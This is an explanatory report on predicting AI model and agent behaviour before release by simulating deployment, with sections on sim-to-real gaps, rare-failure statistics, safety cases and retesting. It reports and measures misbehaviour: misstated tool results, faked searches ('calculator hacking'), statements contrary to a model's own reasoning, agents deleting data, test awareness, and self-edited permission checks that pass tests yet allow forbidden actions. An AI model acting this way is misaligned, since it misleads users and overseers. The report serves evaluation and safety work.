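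### Replaying conversations to an unreleased model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader, a language model with fixed instructions, label each answer for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
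5. After the release, apply the same grader to the new model's real answers and compare the rates.

The new model gives only one answer, so it doesn't matter that the recorded user can't react to it. But the earlier answers in each conversation come from the old model, so the new model has to continue a conversation that might have gone differently if it had written those answers itself.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who didn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others involved misleading the user.

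Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind to the outcome, because the researchers simulated the earlier releases after they had happened. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set, and the researchers corrected some of the figures they compared it with.

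### How close the forecasts were

Knowing whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common is useful for a release decision. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases across the three releases, the rate of some harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

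Three of the six wrong forecasts based on the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model had given an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the forecasts were for no change. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the simulation's forecasts were right in all 4. When the 14 cases with smaller changes are included, the simulation's forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and those based on the difficult prompts in 16.

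The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and then three of the worst, as rates per 100,000 answers.

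| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating something as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
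| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. It implied that the problem would almost disappear, but the problem more than tripled.

Over all 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling the same whether the rate is low or high. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

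A formal test also found no overall gain over reusing the old rates. If the grader flags *K* of *N* real answers, a forecast rate *p* gets the score:

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A forecast scores lower when it makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored lower than the other method on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was not lower (*p* = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about two times in three.

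Common behaviours have the largest effect on the average. The simulation gained a lot because it correctly predicted the rise in false claims about tools, but it lost about as much on false statements of fact and lost further on calculator hacking. These three behaviours account for over 90% of the net difference. The registered analysis also contained a copying error, which put GPT-5.2's rate of false statements at 74 instead of 267.7 and made the simulation look better than it was. Williams and colleagues found and corrected the error after seeing the outcomes.

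The simulation predicted the rate after release better than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. When a rate changes little, the old rate is already a good forecast and is hard to improve on. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change that much, so they can't use this result to decide when to trust the simulation.

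The simulation did better against rates estimated from the difficult prompts, beating them for 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content (*p* = 0.047). However, the researchers had corrected this baseline too after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory. Their original forecasts, made before the release, did not significantly beat either baseline.

Only one release has tested whether the audit can detect new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it with the audit when they later simulated that release. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic, so that release did not provide a second test.

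### Errors from the environment and errors from the traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation runs the model differently from the real service, or because users send the new model different messages from those used in the simulation. After the release, testers can separate these errors by running the released model in the simulation on the messages users have sent it.

Suppose the grader flags 40 in 100,000 of the new model's real answers. In the simulation, it flags 20 in 100,000 of the same model's answers to messages from its own users, and 30 in 100,000 of its answers to messages from the old model's users. The rates of 40 and 20 come from the same traffic, so the simulated environment lowers the rate by a factor of 2. The rates of 20 and 30 come from the same environment, so using the old model's traffic raises the rate by a factor of 1.5. The two errors partly cancel,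 so the forecast of 30 is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the real service, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the four models were successive versions of one product, and a new kind of product could change the traffic much more.

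Forecasts were less accurate when they were based on older conversations. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much weaker models. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Outside auditors could therefore learn something from public data, though much less than OpenAI can from its own.

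A developer can measure the environment error before a release by simulating the current model on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, reports a median error factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 was simulated this way. It then compares the simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with the simulated GPT-5.5, so errors affecting both tend to cancel. The main predicted increase was in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers.

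According to the same report, OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its forecasts of GPT-5.5's behaviour with the actual rates, because it had changed its simulation too much since making them. To be able to check its forecasts, a developer has to keep a working copy of the old measurement procedure until the outcomes are in.

### Simulating the tools of coding agents

An agent that writes software may make hundreds of tool calls during a task, and their results depend on files and online services that keep changing. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

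The tool simulator had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could give the same response to the same call and reproduce faults such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to online services

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, GPT-5.4 would pick the simulated ending half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four.

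This doesn't show that the endings were equivalent, because a more capable judge might still notice a difference. A better test is whether the simulation reproduces known behaviour. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, the simulated rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones within the margins of error. They also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but did not report how these compared with its later behaviour.

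OpenAI has since used the method to compare a newer agent, GPT-6 Astra, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by simulating both on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Misbehaviour counts as serious if a reasonable user wouldn't expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting stored data without asking. With Sol as the judge, Astra's simulated endings passed for real 42.6% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on such tasks, but OpenAI cautions against using it as a direct measure of safety outside the company, where people use the agents differently.

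### Whether the model could tell that it was in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Basing tests on real conversations removes many of the signs of a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier conversations and test runs, and asked whether each was a test or ordinary use. It classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for conventional tests of coding, mathematics and honesty.

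Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also checked the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while answering for signs that it was aware of being tested. It mentioned being in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 0.007% of simulated conversations, 0.018% of real ones, and 26.8% of runs in a group of tests designed to reveal scheming.

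These results concern ordinary conversations and don't carry over to newer coding agents. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so differences between models may explain part of that gap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that the environment is artificial. As models get better at noticing this, developers will have to keep checking simulated results against live use.

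### What this method can't forecast

Replaying ordinary traffic doesn't reveal rare catastrophes. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. Importance sampling could reduce the number of runs needed, but old conversations may not contain the situations that matter. For example, if the new model can make payments and the old one couldn't, few users will have asked the old one to pay a bill. Williams and colleagues don't claim that their forecasts would stay accurate after such a large change in what a model can do.

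Simulating one response at a time also leaves out the effects of a longer exchange. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But those forecasts were for single answers, and some harms, such as a user coming to depend on the model, develop over weeks.

The method also replays each session separately, so it can't show failures that arise only when agents interact, such as an overload when thousands of them contact the same booking service at once.

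A correct forecast doesn't show that the grader is right. If the grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast and measured rates can match and both be too low. The graders for deceptive behaviour also read the model's written reasoning, so they may miss deception that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI ran the study on its own models, with its own graders and private data, so nobody outside the company can fully repeat it.

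### Comparisons with real robots and vehicles

Robotics researchers can check a simulation more directly by giving the same control program the same task in the simulation and on a physical robot. They often report the correlation between simulated and real success rates, which can be high even when the rates are very different. *SimFoundry* (2026) tested three programs on stacking dishes:

| Program | Success on the real robot | Success in simulation |
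|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation between simulated and real performance is 0.88, because the program that did worst on the real robot also did worst in simulation. But π0, which never failed on the real robot, succeeded less than half the time in simulation, so a tester who required a 50% success rate in simulation would have rejected it.

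*MANIGUARD* (2026) made a similar comparison for safety. It tested three programs on a robot arm, running each of 12 combinations of program and conditions 30 times in simulation and 30 times in reality. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely. The simulation could predict which program was safer, but not how unsafe each one was. It also reproduced a fault in which one program knocked over an object in the way before opening a drawer.

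The correlation between simulated and real results also depends on which tasks the researchers include. In *X2Real* (2026), it was 0.96 for general handling tasks and 0.74 when three tasks requiring precision were added. The robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts but in none of the simulated ones.

Both of these simulators made some tasks too hard, but other simulators make tasks too easy. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every program succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Matched attempts had the same result 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the program. When the results differed, 57 attempts succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real robot. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper bound, but the results from the other two simulators show that this isn't a safe general rule.

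*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared several kinds of test using a small physical vehicle and its digital twin. Purely simulated tests and tests that put the physical vehicle in a simulated setting both simplified important aspects of how the vehicle moves and senses its surroundings. Mixed-reality tests, which combine real and simulated surroundings, made the sensor data more realistic without making the vehicle less safe or harder to control.

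Making a simulation more realistic is useful only if it affects the conclusion of a test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of 235 studies, says the central challenge is working out which differences between simulation and reality can affect that conclusion. Even a difference that seems trivial may matter. In *SO-101 Bench*, one program put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of the nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was lighter and easier to knock out of place.

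## From simulated runs to a safety claim

A claim that a failure is rare often rests on many simulated runs in which it never happened. To apply that evidence to the real system, a tester has to infer the twin's failure rate from the runs, and then the real system's failure rate from the twin's. Faster computers allow more runs, which helps only with the first inference.

### What a clean record shows

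Suppose every run in the twin fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very nearly −*p*, so *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Three million runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the twin fails in at most one run in a million. For 99% confidence, the limit after *n* runs without a failure is 4.6/*n*. If one of the *n* runs fails, the 95% limit rises from 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*.

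The formula applies only to independent runs. A tester who starts 3,000 runs from each of 1,000 snapshots of a group of learning agents has three million runs. But a failure that depends on what the agents had learned before the snapshot has had only 1,000 chances to appear, so the limit for that failure is 3 in 1,000. The runs also have to include each condition about as often as it occurs in real use.

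### How the twin's errors enter the claim

The total variation distance between the twin and the real system, *d*, is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event. A failure is one such event, so:

*p*(real) ≤ *p*(twin) + *d*

The distance has to cover whole runs, and small errors add up over a run. Imagine the twin and the real system starting from the same snapshot, and suppose that their probabilities for what happens next never differ by more than *ε* at any step. Mathematicians can then pair the random choices of the two so that both take the same step with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*. After *T* steps they are still together with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ᵀ. As long as they stay together, either both fail or neither does, so:

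*d* ≤ 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵀ ≤ *Tε*

With an error of 0.00001 per step and 1,000 steps, *d* can be as large as 1%. Three million failure-free runs bound the twin's failure rate at one in a million, but the real system's rate could still be about 1%, ten thousand times as high.

This is the worst case, but a simple fault can produce it. Suppose the real network delays a message by more than a second at one step in 100,000, and every such delay makes the agents issue a second charging permit. If the twin's network never has these delays, the real system fails in 1% of runs and the twin in none.

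To bring the gap down to one in a million, engineers would have to reduce the twin's error per step to about one in a billion. To show that even one kind of event missing from the twin is that rare in reality, they would have to observe three billion real steps without it. That is three million real runs, enough to establish the failure rate directly without a twin.

A general measure of similarity therefore can't support a claim about failures much rarer than the measured difference. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is never larger than the total variation distance, because it considers only events in which a quantity stays below some value. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was about 0.15 for descending airliners in the twin of London's airspace. On that evidence alone, even a perfect record in the twin would be compatible with a 15% failure rate in real traffic.

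### Narrower arguments that support stronger claims

Most differences between a twin and reality have nothing to do with the failure in question, so a tester can get a much better limit by taking into account how the failure happens.

One way is to build the twin so that its errors can only overestimate failures. If two chargers read the meter at random seconds, a slower meter can only make them clash more often. If the real meter never lags by more than 10 seconds and the twin's always lags by 15, the difference can only make the twin's clash rate too high, so it adds nothing to the gap. This works only if more delay always means more failures. Timing faults among several agents often break that rule, because they may occur at one particular delay and disappear at longer ones.

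A tester can also bound the twin's error as a ratio. If every path to failure is at most *c* times as likely in reality as in the twin, then the real failure rate is at most *c* times the twin's. This gives a meaning to the safety factor that Reid and colleagues recommend. When *n* simulated runs produce no failures, the factor should multiply the upper limit 3/*n*, not the observed rate of zero. With three million clean runs and *c* = 5, the limit on the real failure rate is five in a million. The assumption is strong, however, because no value of *c* is large enough if a real path to failure is missing from the twin.

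If the failure needs a trigger, real records can show how often the trigger occurs. Suppose the router's log shows a network outage on 1% of nights, the twin's agents mishandle at most one outage in 1,000, and we allow a gap of 1% for the twin's errors during an outage. The failure rate is then at most 0.01 × (0.001 + 0.01), or about 1 in 9,000 nights. The gap applies only on outage nights, so it adds 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. The tester still has to show that the agents can't fail in this way without an outage, which usually requires an argument from their design.

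### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

For averages and common failures, a small number of real tests can make a large number of simulated ones useful, even if the simulation is biased. Suppose a delivery company measures 100 real trips, simulates the same 100 trips in its twin, and then simulates 10,000 others. Let *Y* be a real journey time and *X* a simulated one. The combined estimate is:

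(average *Y* over the 100 trips) + *λ* × (average *X* over the 10,000 trips − average *X* over the 100 trips)

The real trips took 52 minutes on average. The twin's average was 45 minutes for the same trips and 43 for the others. The twin's times are too short, but that doesn't matter, since the company uses them only to learn that its 100 real trips were about 2 minutes slower than usual. With a weight *λ* of 0.9, the estimate is 52 + 0.9 × (43 − 45) = 50.2 minutes.

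Statisticians have long called this technique control variates. Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to predictions from machine learning. If *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results for the same trip, *n* is the number of paired trips and *N* the number of additional simulated ones, the best choice of *λ* leaves this share of the variance:

1 − *ρ*² / (1 + *n*/*N*)

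With a correlation of 0.9 and unlimited simulated trips, 1 − 0.81 = 19% of the variance remains. With 10,000 simulated trips, 19.8% remains, so the 100 real trips give about as much precision as 505 real trips would without a twin. At a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much as 133 would.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the method to robots, using simulated copies of the real test scenes. *Sim2Val* (2025) applies it to automated driving. It used 138 paired drives to estimate how close the car came to other traffic at intersections, with as narrow a margin of error as 807 real drives alone would have given. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, partly because the simulator had reconstructed each scene from the log of the same drive. The real and simulated drives also used the same driving software. A developer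 with a new version would have to collect real drives with it before using the method to evaluate it, so the method is better suited to a pilot than to a decision made before any real use.

The correlation in the formula has to come from matched runs. The robot studies in the previous section mostly reported correlations between the average scores of different programs, which can be high even when the simulation can't predict individual attempts at all.

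*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) shows that matching averages doesn't guarantee any saving in human measurement either. The study used language models to simulate individual survey respondents, each from a real person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects answers, the change in wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the simulated answers by 0.94. But within each version of the wording, the correlation between a person's answer and the simulated one was 0.003. The simulation was roughly right about people in general but didn't predict which person would answer above or below the average.

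Across 12 such experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7%, and in that experiment the simulated effect went in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tested whether simulated answers could make up for the missing participants when a study had recruited only 90% of its planned number. Doing so requires a correlation of at least about 0.32. At the studies' actual sizes, the simulated answers never made up the shortfall in 500 attempts per experiment.

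The next test asked how Democrats and Republicans in the United States think the other party sees them, which should have been easier because each simulated person's party was known and directly relevant. The best of six models reached an average correlation of 0.22, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, even with a weight calculated from the full set of real answers. A newer version of one model matched the averages better than its predecessor but had a slightly lower correlation. Validation that compares only distributions can't detect a low correlation, because shuffling the simulated answers among the respondents would leave every distribution unchanged.

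None of this helps much with rare failures. If all 100 real trips end safely, their outcomes don't vary, so they can't be correlated with anything. The real trips alone show only that the accident rate is probably below about 3%.

### The classic argument against testing for very low rates

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could demonstrate that the most critical software met its required failure rate. The best-known requirement, for civil airliners, was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it exactly would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

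Their argument uses Bayes' theorem, which combines evidence with what an observer believed beforehand. If an observer with no prior opinion sees software run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* = *t*₀, this probability is one half, so an observer must see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

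Prior belief can shorten the test, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In a simple version of the model, prior belief counts as *b* extra hours of failure-free running. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours and can test for 1,000 has to start with *b* = 999,000. The test then supplies only 0.1% of the hours that support the conclusion.

Finding and repairing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are found and repaired first. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose about 3.6 times between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 289 to 1,054 units, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long period without failure.

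Engineers usually reply that they have other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept this and examine how much confidence each kind justifies. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all *n* of its previous uses. With no other information, the probability that it will do so next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still an 8% chance that the next system won't be reliable enough, and this figure assumes that the new project is like the old ones.

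Redundancy looks more promising, but it helps less when systems tend to fail together. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. In experiments, separately written programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Agents that run on the same base model may share blind spots, which would weaken redundancy in the same way.

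A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong about either. A clean test record, a good development history and redundancy together give more confidence than any one of them alone. Littlewood and Strigini judge that this combined evidence still falls well short of supporting a claim of only one failure in a billion hours.

A twin can run a billion hours on enough computers, which seems to answer the part of their argument about time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests on emulators feasible, but point out that other doubts then limit what the tests can show, such as whether the test equipment is right and whether the program that judges the results can recognise a failure. The gap term quantifies the same kind of doubt.

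They also reject a common reading of their work, that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They now put more weight on the chance that a system has no faults. If engineers are 99% sure that a small program is faultless, and sure that it would fail at most once in 10,000 uses if it does have faults, its probability of failure per use is at most 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. This argument could work for a short program that switches off a charger. It is hard to see how anyone could justify 99% confidence that a language-model agent has no faults.

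Some practitioners think that assigning failure probabilities to design faults tempts people to delude themselves. Others cite the 1993 argument to defend certifying software without numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which practices make software safer are already disagreeing about probabilities. The same tension appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

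In practice, the most useful response has been to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need such a low failure rate. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry at the time didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms.

### A short safety case for a fleet of charging agents

The same approach works for agents. Suppose a delivery depot has 40 electric vans, each with an agent that controls its charger. The supply cable can carry 300 kilowatts, and all the chargers together could draw 440. The company wants to release a new version of the agents for three months. Its main claim is that the chance of overheating the cable on any night is below one in a million.

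The company tries to show this for the agents combined with a separate cut-out. The cut-out has no connection to the agents and switches off the chargers if the load stays above 300 kilowatts. The cable overheats only if the agents cause an overload and the cut-out also fails.

| Supporting claim | What simulation contributes | What other evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agents overload the cable on at most 1 night in 1,000 | 30,000 independent simulated nights without an overload, which limit the rate in the twin to 1 in 10,000 | Measurements at the depot that justify a factor of 10 for the twin's errors |
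| The twin leaves out no important cause of overload | Injected faults, which show what kinds of event would matter | Incident records, and a supervised restart of the real depot after a power cut |
| The cut-out fails at most once in 1,000 overloads | Nothing | 3,000 tests of the physical device without a failure |
| The causes of overload don't also disable the cut-out | Very little | Inspection of the wiring and settings |
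| The agents at the depot are the ones that were tested | Nothing | Records of their code, models, tools and memory |
| Conditions stay within the twin's validity domain | The limits of that domain, once measurements have confirmed them | Live monitoring, with a switch to slow, fixed charging outside the limits |

Multiplying the first rate by the cut-out's rate gives one in a million. Each limit has 95% confidence, so their product has at least 90% confidence, provided everything else in the table holds.

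The fourth row deserves the most suspicion. If someone wrongly records the cable's capacity as 400 kilowatts, the agents will use the wrong limit, an electrician will set the cut-out to it, and the twin will show no overload because its engineers used the same record. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of this mistake matters far more than anything the simulations have measured. Checking the label on the cable would therefore provide better evidence than simulating another million nights.

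Without the cut-out, the agents would have to meet the one-in-a-million limit themselves. Keeping the factor of 10 for the twin's errors would require 30 million clean simulated nights, which may be feasible. But the factor would have to hold for events that happen on one night in a million, and the depot would need more than 8,000 years of records to check that.

The case for the twin can form a module of the larger safety case. Keane and colleagues note that a safety argument for using the airspace twin operationally would depend on their case for its accuracy and fidelity. The company and, where the public is at risk, a regulator must decide whether a risk of one in a million is safe enough, because no simulation can determine that.

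### What regulators require of simulation evidence

The most detailed official rules concern automated vehicles. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how national authorities approve fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on public roads.

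Before simulated results count, the simulator has to pass a credibility assessment. It covers how the manufacturer manages the software, the experience of the people who use it, what the models assume, where the data come from, and how well the manufacturer has checked the code and compared it with reality. The manufacturer has to:

- state what the simulation is for and the conditions in which it is valid
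- find the settings that affect the results most, and estimate how uncertain they are
- carry that uncertainty through to the results and add safety margins where necessary
- keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence, and be able to repeat random runs exactly
- collect all this in a "simulation handbook", which the authority can check with physical tests

The manufacturer also chooses how accurate the simulator has to be and justifies the choice. This flexibility is reasonable because the right tolerance depends on the test, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the authority's ability to challenge the justification. The manufacturer must also choose validation scenarios so that the simulator will perform the same way outside them, which no set of scenarios can guarantee.

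A footnote in the regulation suggests an indicative target of one death in ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure. By the rule of three, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about five and a half years for a fleet of 1,500 vehicles each driving ten hours a day. The credibility assessment gives a manufacturer a well-documented simulator with known errors on the chosen measures, but as the gap term shows, that doesn't establish a rate of one in ten million. The target also needs support from the vehicle's design and from experience on the road.

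The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed these rules in March 2026. Originally, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The amendment lets them sell automated valet parking in unlimited numbers if it meets extra requirements, including a top speed of 30 kilometres per hour and a set of parking tests. The rules on simulator credibility stay the same.

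The United Nations also writes vehicle regulations, which many countries apply. Its regulation on driver control assistance systems, also on EUR-Lex, contains its own principles for assessing the credibility of simulators. With these systems, the driver remains responsible and must watch the road. The Commission still described the UN framework for automated driving as "evolving" in March 2026, and it changed several EU definitions to match that framework. Outside road transport, DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has published a recommended practice for assuring digital twins.

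EU approval also requires the manufacturer to report every year on how its vehicles have performed and to show that the results are consistent with the safety assessment made before they went on sale. It must report serious occurrences to the authorities without delay. An authority can therefore compare a claim based partly on simulation with what happened on the road, although for the rarest accidents it may have to wait many years for enough data.

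## Retesting a system that changes itself

The safety case for the delivery depot assumes that the 40 charging agents there are the ones the company tested. If the agents keep learning, this assumption becomes false within days. A test result applies only to one version of an agent working among particular versions of other agents.

Suppose the agents charge the vans after midnight, and an update makes them start at 6 p.m. because evening electricity has become cheaper. The old runs no longer show what the agents will do. At 6 p.m. vans are still arriving and uploading their delivery records, so messages between agents take longer than they ever did at night. The vans also compete for the cable with the warehouse heater, whose agent learned to run it in the evening, when the cable was nearly idle. The slow messages and the competing heater can take the depot outside the twin's validity domain,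 even though nobody has changed the twin.

Evidence can also stop being valid when the agent hasn't changed. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check permissions, so that they would use fewer resources. One way to do this was to check a user's permission once, remember the answer, and check again only when the version number on the user's access token changed. The edited programs passed every test. The researchers then made permission depend on information held elsewhere, which could change while the version number stayed the same. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 now carried out actions that were no longer allowed. The original programs, which checked every time, were still correct.

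A test record should list everything the result depends on: the agent's code, model, memory and tools; the versions of the other agents; the rules and services the agents work with; and the version of the twin. A change to any of these is a reason to test again.

### A continuous testing pipeline

For the depot, a full cycle of retesting could look like this:

1. Trigger. Someone proposes an update, an agent's memory changes by more than a set amount, or the electricity company changes its prices.
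2. Snapshot. The twin copies the depot's current state, including what each agent has learned.
3. Regression and what-if runs. Regression runs repeat situations that earlier versions handled safely. What-if runs compare the old and new versions from the same snapshot.
4. Release gate. The update goes no further unless it meets limits that the company set beforehand.
5. Shadow operation. The new version receives live data and makes decisions, but the chargers don't carry them out.
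6. Limited release. A few vans get the new version.
7. Monitoring. Staff compare the depot's behaviour with the twin's predictions.
8. Rollback. If something goes wrong, the company restores an earlier version.
9. Revised twin. Engineers correct the twin with the new measurements and repeat the tests whose results could change.

Nobody seems to have built the whole cycle for learning agents. *Model-Driven Continuous Validation Using Adversarial Testing in a Digital Twin* (Singh, 2025), a technical disclosure from Google, proposes running adversarial tests in an isolated twin while a second process monitors the live software. Findings from both would go into one permanent record of evidence. The disclosure describes what such a system "may" do and reports no results.

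Dobaj and colleagues did build the shadow and switching steps, for programs that control industrial equipment. The new program receives the same sensor signals as the old one, while software blocks its commands to the equipment. The new program runs at a lower priority, and the system stops it if it uses too many of the computer's resources. Both programs work in fixed cycles, so the system can switch between them at the end of a cycle. It can also switch back, because the old program keeps running. On a demonstrator with cycles shorter than a millisecond, the test caused no interruption. Dobaj and colleagues leave detailed timing and behaviour under uncertain conditions to future work. The demonstrator also doesn't establish whether the new program is safe. An operator has to judge that before switching.

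For the last step, Mertens and Denil re-estimated the parameters of a twin of a laboratory crane. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) describes a control cycle in which a robot must check that a planned adaptation is safe before carrying it out. The paper lists assurance after an adaptation as an open problem.

Shadow operation has the same weakness as replay, because the surroundings don't respond to the new version. Suppose an agent asks for another 10 kilowatts less every minute until the meter falls below a target. In shadow operation its requests have no effect, so after ten minutes it is asking for 100 kilowatts less. If the company put it in control at that point, charging would drop suddenly for no good reason. Engineers can reset the agent's state at the switch, but its decisions in the later minutes are still weak evidence of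 how it would behave in control.

A limited release lets the new version act, but only on a small scale. Four vans over two weeks give 56 van-nights. If the new version mishandles 1% of van-nights, the company has only a 43% chance of seeing it happen. It has almost no chance of seeing the failure it fears most, an overloaded cable when many chargers start at once. Four 11-kilowatt chargers starting together add 44 kilowatts, which a 300-kilowatt cable can usually carry, but 40 would add 440. The company therefore has to look for that failure in the twin.

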